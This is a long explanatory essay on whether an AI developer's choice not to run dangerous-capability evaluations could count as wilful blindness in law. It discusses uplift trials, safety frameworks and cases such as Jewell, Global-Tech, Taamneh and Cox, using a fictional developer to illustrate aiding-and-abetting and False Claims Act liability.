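# When an AI developer's decision not to test counts as deliberate ignorance

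## Capability tests, legal notice and the law of wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. American lawyers also call this deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. The usual example is a courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to open it. The doctrine matters most where a statute applies only to people who act "knowingly", because a defendant could otherwise escape liability by not looking.

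Before releasing a large AI model, a company can test it for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a pathogen. A bad result means more work, delay and expense, and it leaves a record that the company knew of the danger, so a company might prefer not to test. No court appears to have decided whether a company that made this choice "knew" what the test would have shown, so any answer has to be argued by analogy from cases about other defendants. The two most important are *United States v. Jewell*, about a man who drove a car across the Mexican border, and *Global-Tech v. SEB*, about a maker of deep fryers.

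### What a capability evaluation involves

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a specified thing. Developers need these tests because a model's abilities emerge from training instead of being built one at a time. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". The paper describes a procedure that starts by identifying how someone could use the model to do harm. Evaluators then devise proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to perform them. If it can, the developer acts on the result, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

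*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of testing for misuse. Automated assessments give the model many tasks with little human supervision. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials are designed like drug trials, in which some participants get the model, others do not, and the evaluators compare how well each group does.

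These methods require very different amounts of work. A developer can rerun an existing set of automated questions on each new model, but an uplift trial is a much larger undertaking. The biggest public one in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance in a biosafety laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

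The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and one of whose researchers worked on it. That is between the costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff and time were harder to find than money. The trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year, while developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Outside testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators who get more time produce more reliable results, but the extra time may delay the release.

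*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes avoiding the delay by forecasting harmful uplift from scores on ordinary public benchmarks, using past trials to work out how the two are related. The forecast would come from a regression, U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the weight given to that score. Developers would then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift exceeds a set limit. If this works, it also affects the legal analysis, because a developer could have a cheap and fairly specific warning before deciding whether to pay for an expensive human trial.

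The 2025 trial's results were partly reassuring. Only 4 of 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

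Those models are now old, and a positive result is no longer a remote possibility for a developer at the frontier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. A 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most mild uplift, but a 2026 study of 57 novices found that they were about four times as accurate with AI, though on computer-based tasks, not laboratory work. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon.

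### What follows from a positive result

Large developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. If the risk remaining after existing safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold.

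Doubt can be enough for a developer to treat a model as past a capability threshold. OpenAI has done so when it could not rule out that a model had crossed one. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because its biological tests could not rule out the relevant level of uplift, according to the model's *System card*.

Safeguards are expensive to build and run. METR estimates that recent filters for weapons-related questions took teams of software engineers months. Safeguards also narrow the market. Anthropic sells its September 2026 model to the public only in a form that blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and keeps the more permissive version for vetted customers. After OpenAI's models reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’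 Cyber Threshold* reported that monitoring uses a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

Anthropic also commits to testing its models regularly against its thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. Such commitments were voluntary at first, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI now presents its framework as the document that SB 53 requires.

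A positive result also produces unpublished documents, such as raw scores, draft reports and emails about what to do next. In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant material from the other through a process called discovery, and a judge can order a reluctant company to comply. Confidential requests for legal advice are generally exempt, but an engineer's test report generally is not, and copying a lawyer on the email it is sent in does not by itself make it exempt.

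### Why a test result is legal notice

Legal notice is information that lets a court find that a company knew, or had reason to know, of a danger. Juries cannot observe a state of mind directly, so they infer it from what the defendant had seen and done. A comment to the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from 1962, describes the usual reasoning, and the Ninth Circuit quoted it in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Courts infer that someone knew an existing fact from "notice of substantial probability of its existence", unless the defendant shows an honest belief to the contrary.

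A positive evaluation fits that description about as well as any document could. The company's own staff wrote and dated it, and it went to the people who decide on releases. If someone later uses the model to make a pathogen, a claimant or prosecutor can show a jury the report. Managers who say they honestly believed the model was harmless will then have to explain why they disbelieved their own test.

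A test can provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous but only weak evidence that it is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that success on a task proves the model has at least that much ability, while failure may only mean that the evaluators did not draw the ability out. In the paper's computer security example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws in one set of tests. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A clean result still helps to show that the company took care, which can help in a negligence case. But for a company concerned only about a charge of knowing wrongdoing, testing seems to carry more risk than benefit, so the temptation not to test is easy to understand.

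### The ladder of mental states

The importance of the missing report depends on which state of mind a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. The Model Penal Code ranks four states of mind, from most to least blameworthy. In the examples below, a contractor blows up a disused building and somebody dies.

| Mental state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | She fires the charge in order to kill a rival who is inside. |
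| Knowledge | Being aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | She only wants to clear the site, but she has just watched a man walk in, and she fires anyway. |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it | She knows that debris may hit the road and fires without closing it. |
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care, whether or not one noticed the risk | She never thinks about the road, though any careful contractor would have. |

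Suppose now that she hears what sound like voices inside, tells the foreman not to look, and fires. She has not confirmed that anyone is there, so in a strict sense she does not know it. But calling her reckless would put her on the same level as the contractor who gambled on an open road, and many people would think she is worse than that. Courts deal with cases like hers through the doctrine of wilful blindness, and where it applies they treat her as if she knew.

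### The secret compartment: *United States v. Jewell*

English courts treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge before American courts did. In *Regina v. Sleep* (1861), a prosecution over government naval stores, the court held that a jury could convict a man who knew the goods belonged to the government or had wilfully shut his eyes to the fact. In 1882 a federal trial judge in New Jersey told jurors that nobody could deliberately shut out "all sources of information" and then plead ignorance.

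The case American lawyers know best came almost a century later. Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered to sell them marijuana. By their account, they declined, and he then offered $100 for driving a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because, he testified, the offer didn't sound right. Jewell accepted. According to a federal drug agent, Jewell said afterwards that he had thought the car probably contained something illegal, had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and had found nothing, so he assumed that the people at the border would find nothing either. At trial he admitted noticing "a void" in the trunk, which he did not investigate. Behind it, a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat held 110 pounds of marijuana worth $6,250.

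The charges required proof that Jewell acted knowingly. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if he was unaware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. They also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, deliberate ignorance would become a defence that drug traffickers would exploit.

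The majority meant the rule to be narrow and borrowed a limit from the English scholar Glanville Williams, who confined the doctrine to cases in which "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". The four dissenters thought the jury instruction had missed this limit, because it did not tell jurors that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. They gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico and who decides to carry it home without finding out what is inside. They considered him entirely innocent unless he has reason to think it contains drugs.

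That criticism has largely prevailed. Under the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, jurors must find both that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and that he deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if he actually believed the fact was false, or if he was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### The copied deep fryer: *Global-Tech v. SEB*

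The test that governs most arguments about wilful blindness today comes from a Supreme Court patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011; opinions available through FindLaw).

SEB, a French company, invented a home deep fryer whose outside stays cool and patented it in the United States in 1991. The fryer sold very well there. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer and subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer it bought had no American patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

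Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, but did not tell him that it had copied the design from SEB. He searched, failed to find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 wrote a letter stating that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began shipping fryers to Sunbeam that same month, and Sunbeam undercut SEB on price. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the suit in April, and Pentalpha then sold the same fryer to two more American retailers, Fingerhut and Montgomery Ward.

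After settling with Sunbeam, SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court has held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe. Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent before April 1998, and SEB had no direct evidence that it had. The jury found for SEB, and the specialist patent appeals court upheld the verdict because Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB held a patent.

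The Supreme Court rejected that standard and still ruled against Pentalpha, by eight votes to one, with Justice Kennedy objecting that wilful blindness is not knowledge. Writing for the majority, Justice Alito found that the federal appeals courts, for all their differences in wording, seemed to agree on two requirements:

1. The defendant must personally believe it highly probable that some fact is true.
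2. The defendant must also take deliberate steps so as not to find out.

The majority chose these requirements to distinguish wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A reckless defendant "merely knows" of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing. A negligent one should have known of a similar risk but did not. A wilfully blind one believes that the wrongdoing is highly probable and acts to avoid confirming it. The lower court erred by accepting a known risk instead of requiring belief in a high probability, and by accepting indifference instead of requiring active efforts not to know.

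Pentalpha's conduct met even the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, testified that the company had done market research and gathered as much information as possible, so it knew how well SEB's fryer was selling. It also thought the technology valuable enough to copy. Sham was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually lack American patent markings. A jury could conclude from this that he believed the fryer was very probably patented. There was also evidence that Pentalpha deliberately avoided finding out. It chose an overseas model to copy and, more tellingly, did not tell its lawyer that it had copied the fryer. The majority could imagine no motive for that silence except to be able to claim plausible deniability later.

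The decision also extended the doctrine beyond criminal law. Given its long use in federal prosecutions, the majority saw no reason why it should not apply in a civil suit for induced patent infringement. The doctrine can therefore apply to companies as well as drug couriers, but it is not a general ground for suing anyone, because it only establishes knowledge where another rule already makes knowledge relevant.

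### A developer deciding whether to test

Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, has a published framework that sets its threshold for biological risk at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Before releasing its last model, Larkfield ran automated tests, brought in virologists as a red team and paid for an uplift trial. The model came close to the threshold without crossing it, and the evaluators reported that they were not very confident in the result.

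Larkfield has finished training its next model, which is larger than the last one and scores higher on general science benchmarks. Nobody has run the biological tests on it. The release is three weeks away, and a new uplift trial would take at least two months, though the automated tests would be much quicker. If either showed that the model had crossed the threshold, Larkfield would have to strengthen its filters, restrict some customers and report the finding, and the report would stay in its files. At a meeting about the release, someone suggests skipping the biological evaluation altogether.

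Real developers have been in similar positions. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, which is higher than Larkfield's, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then tested the successor and judged in September, "with some uncertainty", that this model also fell short. It kept the biological safeguards in place and published its reasoning. Larkfield has the same kind of warning from its last model but is considering releasing the new one untested. If it does, and somebody uses the model to make a pathogen, a court will first want to establish what the people at that meeting already believed.

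## Which fact the developer would have to be ignorant of

Only some of the beliefs that people at Larkfield's meeting may have held about the untested model could matter in law. Wilful blindness only stands in for knowledge, so a prosecutor or claimant must first identify the fact that the offence or claim requires the defendant to have known, then show that Larkfield avoided learning that fact. If the claim requires no knowledge, as in ordinary negligence, the doctrine makes no difference.

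Suppose that Larkfield releases the model untested, a customer uses it to make a pathogen, and several people fall ill. A court could ask about three different facts:

1. Ability: the model could give a novice meaningful help in making the pathogen.
2. Misuse: this customer was going to use it that way.
3. Harm: people would fall ill as a result.

The tests that Larkfield skipped could have revealed only the model's ability. An uplift trial shows how much a model helps a group of volunteers, but not who will buy a subscription or why. The customer may not have formed his plan by the day of release. Larkfield could learn of the misuse only by reading what he typed, which it can do if it runs the model on its own computers but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. The harm depends on the misuse and on much else, such as whether he can get the materials and how soon doctors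 recognise the disease.

The doctrine also fits harm poorly. Courts have applied wilful blindness to existing circumstances, such as the contents of a suitcase, but the law professor Kenneth Simons writes in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that they have not applied it to results such as a death. Simons gives the example of an arsonist who turns off a video feed from the house she is about to burn because she does not want to know that someone inside is likely to die. In such a case, prosecutors can instead argue extreme indifference to human life, which can support a murder charge without proof that she knew anyone would die.

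That leaves the ability and the misuse, and most of the laws that might apply to Larkfield depend on the misuse. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines behaviour that red teams commonly find, such as an early version of GPT-4 readily responding to a request about making a dangerous chemical at home with basic kitchen supplies. It concludes that there are many obstacles to holding a developer legally liable for such behaviour.

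### Aiding another person's crime

Under the federal aiding-and-abetting statute, a person who aids a federal crime is "punishable as a principal", as if he had committed it himself. The courts have mostly defined the required state of mind. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated that the helper must take an affirmative act and "intend to facilitate" the offence. It also repeated Judge Learned Hand's 1938 formula, under which the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

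Releasing a model is an affirmative act, so Larkfield could not say that it merely failed to act. The prosecutor would have difficulty proving intention. Even if the jury treated Larkfield as having known exactly what the model could do, it would have found only that Larkfield sold a product it knew to be useful to a poisoner, as many shops do. The U.S. Supreme Court has explained that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for every criminal misuse of his goods, even if he knows that some fraction of buyers will misuse them.

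A seller can be held responsible for helping a customer break the law, as a mail-order pharmacy was in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which the justices used as a contrast. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times that amount of morphine. It gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that law-breaking doctors were buying from it. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it noticed a particular customer asking about pathogens week after week and offered him a cheaper plan with the filters off. A capability evaluation would be a small part of the evidence against that developer.

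English law has a similar requirement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that this intent includes knowing the existing facts that make the other person's act criminal. Wilful blindness could count as that knowledge. But the relevant facts would be about the customer, such as what he was making and why, so testing the model would still not reveal them.

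All of this assumes a human criminal. When an AI agent does the damage on its own, there may be no criminal for the developer to aid. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no current offence squarely fits such a case and proposes a new one that would apply regardless of what the company knew.

### General knowledge and specific knowledge

Courts have repeatedly dealt with companies that know some of their customers are breaking the law but not which ones. *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) raised both this problem and wilful blindness. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube over tens of thousands of clips that users had uploaded without permission. A copyright statute protects websites from such claims unless they know of infringing material or are aware of facts that make it apparent. Viacom had a survey in which YouTube's staff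 estimated that at least three-quarters of the site's streams contained copyrighted material.

The federal appeals court in New York ruled that YouTube would lose its protection only if it knew or was aware of specific infringements, so general knowledge of this kind was not enough. The court accepted that wilful blindness could count as knowledge, but only if YouTube had been wilfully blind to specific infringements. It sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled for YouTube again in 2013.

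For Larkfield, the equivalent of a specific clip is a specific customer account. If the safety team reports that one customer keeps asking how to grow a pathogen, and a manager closes the report unread, the manager may well be wilfully blind to that customer's misuse. Skipping a test before release is different, because there is not yet a particular customer whose misuse the manager could be blind to.

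The Supreme Court took a similar approach to a knowing-assistance statute in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Federal law lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The justices read "aids and abets" as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's case digest, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed by an ISIS member in a Turkish nightclub had sued several social-media companies, alleging that the companies knew ISIS supporters were recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to find and remove them. All nine justices ruled against the family because the companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users and had at most "stood back and watched".

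Because the statute uses the word "knowingly", wilful blindness could in principle matter. But even if a jury treated Larkfield as knowing what its model could do, that would be less than the family in *Taamneh* alleged, which was that the social-media companies knew terrorists were already using their services. A claimant would do better to stress how direct the help was. The justices thought the link between the platforms and the nightclub attack was weak, but a model that talks an attacker through growing the pathogen he later releases is much closer to the crime than a website that hosts recruitment videos. No court appears to have decided how much that closeness should count.

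Under some criminal statutes, prosecutors can prove knowledge instead of intention. One makes it a crime to provide material support, which can include services and expert advice, "knowing or intending" that someone will use it for any of a list of offences that includes biological weapons offences. Wilful blindness could decide a case under that statute. But the defendant must know how someone will use the support, so evidence about a particular customer would again matter more than evidence about the model.

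In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico's government sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021, seeking to hold them responsible for not looking into their dealers' conduct. It alleged that a small minority of dealers sold most of the guns that reached traffickers and that the manufacturers had adopted "a see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach" to distribution. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to find out which. It still ruled unanimously that the manufacturers had been indifferent but had not assisted the crimes. Failing to monitor the dealers was "passive nonfeasance", which rarely supports liability unless the company has a separate legal duty to act.

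A special statute shields gun makers from most such suits, but the justices decided this point under the general law of aiding and abetting, so their reasoning could protect an AI developer too. A law requiring developers to test might create the separate duty, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intention.

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. In roughly two years it received 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. In that time it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other record companies $1 billion.

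In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The seven-justice majority held that a provider is not liable just because it knows customers will use its service to infringe copyright. The provider must intend that use, and a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority seemingly rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

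If knowledge is not enough for liability, a claimant who proved wilful blindness, which is a substitute for knowledge, in a case like Cox's would still have to prove encouragement or tailoring. However, the majority decided only a copyright question, and Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought it had gone too far. She applied the common law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable for the shooting without having wanted it.

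Even so, she agreed that Cox should win. The notices identified a connection, which a whole household or a neighbour with the password might be using, so Cox did not know who the infringers were. An AI developer may know more, because a user's messages can show what he is trying to do, and ignoring them could be risky. But a court cannot infer anyone's plans from a skipped evaluation. Wilful blindness also probably could not satisfy a rule that requires near certainty, because it requires belief only in a high probability.

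### False statements to government buyers

An untested ability matters far more under the False Claims Act, which the federal government uses against people who cheat it out of money. *False claims*, in the U.S. Code, covers anyone who "knowingly" presents a false claim for payment or uses a false statement material to one. A person acts knowingly if he has actual knowledge of the information, "acts in deliberate ignorance of the truth or falsity of the information", or acts in "reckless disregard" of its truth or falsity. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud.

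Suppose a federal agency wants to buy access to Larkfield's new model and asks the company to certify that the model is below its biological threshold. Larkfield signs without testing and sends its invoices. If the model is in fact above the threshold, the certificate is false. To be liable, Larkfield must have known, or deliberately avoided learning, that the model was above the threshold. It does not matter whether any customer misuses the model or anyone falls ill. The certificate must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the payment, and it probably is because the agency specifically asked for it. Larkfield could owe three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty. Private individuals can also sue in the government's name, so one of the people at the meeting could start the case.

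The government's task is easier here than under *Global-Tech*. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that deliberate ignorance covers defendants who are aware of a substantial risk that their statements are false and intentionally avoid confirming it. A substantial risk is less than the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. Reckless disregard also counts, so the government could win without proving avoidance if Larkfield was conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the certificate was false.

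Much depends on the wording of the certificate. If Larkfield writes that it has tested the model when it has not, it actually knows that the statement is false, and the government does not need to prove deliberate ignorance. If it writes only that it is "not aware" of any dangerous ability, the sentence may be literally true because nobody tested, and the government would have to argue that it was misleading. A developer that makes no statement about dangerous abilities is even harder to hold liable. The Act also concerns claims for money, so it would generally not cover a false safety report to a regulator, because the report is not a request for payment.

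### Whether a risk can be the fact

Larkfield's lawyers might object that the company ignored only a chance that somebody would come to harm, and that a chance is not a fact. *Global-Tech* supports this objection, since the majority there refused to treat a "known risk" as knowledge. Some of the philosophy supports it too. A person can be aware that it is raining only if it really is raining, but Simons points out that scholars disagree about whether a risk can be "real" in a similar way. If it cannot, there was no fact for Larkfield to be ignorant of.

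This objection applies to the harm and, at the time of release, to the misuse. Larkfield had only a forecast of either, and a company that goes ahead despite a bad forecast is reckless. A legislature can change this by making danger itself the fact that a defendant must know. The federal Clean Water Act, for example, has a more serious offence for polluters who know they are putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a prosecutor would need a similar statute covering AI models.

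The objection is much weaker when the fact in question is the model's ability. Once training has finished, the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, no longer change. Whether they enable it to produce working instructions is already settled, and a test would reveal it, much as opening the secret compartment would have revealed Jewell's marijuana. Uplift is an average over many novices, but it is still a fact about the model and not a forecast. A drug that lowers the death rate from a disease likewise has that property before anyone runs a trial, although nobody can say in advance which patients it will save.

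The comparison with Jewell's car is imperfect, because the marijuana was there regardless of who looked, while a model's performance depends partly on the tools and prompts people give it. Careful evaluators might also disagree about whether the model's help was "meaningful". A prosecutor would do better to name a narrower fact, such as that the model, with its filters off, gives correct instructions for one step that novices usually fail. Timing also matters, because any statement about what a half-trained model will eventually do is again a forecast.

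The prosecutor must also prove that the ability existed, because, as Simons notes, nobody can know something that is false. Experts could probably show this by running the missing test on a saved copy of the model. But the more narrowly the prosecutor defines the ability, the harder it is to show that anyone at Larkfield suspected the model had that ability, rather than suspecting only that it might be dangerous in some way.

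## How strongly the developer must already suspect

Wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* first requires that the defendant itself believed the fact was highly probable, which is the suspicion element. The Supreme Court said the defendant must "subjectively" believe this, so jurors have to decide what this defendant believed, even if a sensible person would have believed more. According to Simons, appeals courts have ruled it improper for a jury instruction to mention a "reasonable person" or what the defendant "should have known". A prosecutor therefore has to show that people at Larkfield worried about its new model, and cannot win by showing that any competent AI developer would have. Which people at Larkfield count is a separate question.

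The developer need not have had the suspicion in mind at the moment of release. Simons imagines a driver who puts a loaded gun in his briefcase and, minutes later, drives to work thinking about other things. The driver is probably still carrying the gun knowingly, but he would not be if he had loaded it a year ago and forgotten. A Larkfield manager who read the last model's test report in the spring is in much the same position as the driver who packed the gun minutes earlier.

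Claimants look for a defendant's own written statements to prove what he believed. In *Grosvenor Property Developers Limited (In Liquidation) v Portner Law Limited* (2025), an English High Court case, a property company's liquidators sued a law firm for dishonestly assisting a fraud. The two men who ran the company had misappropriated about £7 million of its investors' money. Some of it passed through the law firm's account in deals that a partner, Daniel Broughton, handled for one of the men, Sanjiv Varma, and Varma's son. Months before Broughton took them on as clients, another client had emailed him about Varma: "This guy is dodgy." Broughton replied that such a convoluted process made him think "something is not quite right!" The judge found that Broughton had repeatedly turned a blind eye and had sometimes been actively dishonest, according to a case note from Hailsham Chambers, a London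 barristers' chambers.

Larkfield's internal chat could supply the same kind of evidence. If a researcher had written there that the new model was "70% to trip the bio threshold", the message would show the prosecutor what the researcher believed and how strongly.

### What counts as a high probability

American courts mostly require awareness of a "high probability" that the fact exists. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows of a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence". The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction and *Global-Tech* also use the phrase "high probability", and none of the three gives a percentage. The Code is broader in one respect, because it counts this awareness as knowledge even if the person did nothing to avoid learning the truth.

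Simons researched hundreds of recent cases and found that courts almost never define "high probability". It could mean 20%, 40% or something close to certainty. He is nearly sure that the Code's drafters meant more than 50%. They required only a "substantial" risk for recklessness, so a high probability has to be greater than that. They also wrote in their commentary that the Code is narrower than an Ohio statute that requires only that a fact be "probable".

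The few judges who have tried to explain the phrase differ. The Eighth Circuit has asked whether the defendant knew of facts suggesting that crime was "probably afoot", while the Second Circuit has referred to circumstances that were "overwhelmingly suspicious". In a 2014 case, three years after *Global-Tech*, the Eleventh Circuit accepted that prosecutors could prove either awareness of a high probability or a deliberate effort to avoid learning the facts. If they proved the second, they did not have to prove any particular level of suspicion.

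The level of suspicion required, whatever the exact figure, is higher than the level of doubt at which careful developers add safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out dangerous uplift. A company can honestly say that it cannot rule something out whether it thinks the chance is 10% or 60%. Such a statement in a system card proves that the company noticed a risk, which helps show recklessness, but a prosecutor relying on wilful blindness would need to know how likely the company thought the risk was.

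### An honest belief that the model is safe

A defendant can also defeat the suspicion element by showing that he believed the opposite. The Model Penal Code's definition does not apply to someone who "actually believes" that the fact does not exist, and the Ninth Circuit's instruction contains the same exception. The two-part test in *Global-Tech* omits it, but Simons finds it in most of the recent jury instructions.

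The exception is harder to apply than it looks. Simons describes Ben, who thinks there is a 70% chance that his package contains drugs but believes that it does not. Simons thinks holding both views borders on incoherence. The exception makes sense if a lower figure counts as a high probability, but it then produces odd results. Jen and Ken each put the chance at 40%, and each decides not to look. Jen has concluded that there are no drugs and Ken has not reached a conclusion, so only Jen has a defence. Simons doubts that this difference should decide who is guilty.

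Justice Kennedy used a similar point in his *Global-Tech* dissent (available through FindLaw) to attack the whole doctrine of deliberate ignorance. He argued that a company can believe its product very probably infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. In his view, such a company does not know that its product infringes.

Suppose two managers at Larkfield both think there is a 40% chance that the new model is over the threshold. One decides that it is probably fine and stops thinking about it. The other admits that she does not know. The exception protects the first manager, who made up his mind on thin evidence, better than the second, who was more careful. This seems to be a defect in the rule, though jurors can limit the damage by refusing to believe him.

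Jurors are entitled to doubt a manager who says he was sure the model was harmless when nobody had tested it. In English cases about dishonesty, a defendant's belief does not have to be reasonable, but if it is unreasonable, that is evidence that he never held it. American jurors can reason the same way, so the manager will have to explain what made him sure.

The developer's belief must also be about what the model itself can do. A developer can believe "Our filters will stop anyone from misusing it" while being certain that the underlying model is dangerous. "Novices can't turn good instructions into a virus" is a relevant belief because it concerns the model's ability to help them. The 2025 laboratory trial gave that view some support, but it has less now that Anthropic has reported meaningful help with known weapons.

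### *The Star Sea*: suspicion of a specific fact

English lawyers call wilful blindness "blind-eye" or "Nelsonian" knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. Their leading case concerns the *Star Sea*, a ship on which an engineer's torch started a fire in the engine room in May 1990. After about two and a half hours, the master used the carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out.

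The owners claimed on their insurance. Under a 1906 statute, the insurers did not have to pay for a loss caused by the ship's unseaworthiness if the owners had known about it when the ship sailed. The insurers argued that the owners had blind-eye knowledge that the master was incompetent and that the dampers, the flaps that should have cut off the fire's air, were defective.

The owners won in the House of Lords in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). Lord Clyde saw no finding that they had suspected the master of any incompetence, let alone incompetence in the respect that mattered, or that they had any suspicion about the dampers. Lord Scott gave the fullest statement of the rule, which the Court of Appeal later quoted at length in *Bank of India v Morris* (2005). He warned that suspicion can mean anything from a vague unease to a firm belief,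 and said that for blind-eye knowledge it must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". Otherwise, he reasoned, a court would be treating gross negligence as knowledge.

In *Wilful blindness*, Corker also quotes Lord Hobhouse as saying that an owner who did not inquire because he "believed that there was nothing wrong" does not have blind-eye knowledge.

The English rule differs from the American one on badly founded suspicions. A Larkfield engineer might be 90% sure that the new model can design pathogens only because it once gave her a strange answer about the weather. If the model has that ability, she meets the American test as worded in *Global-Tech*, because she believed the ability was highly probable. She probably fails the English test, because her suspicion was not firmly grounded.

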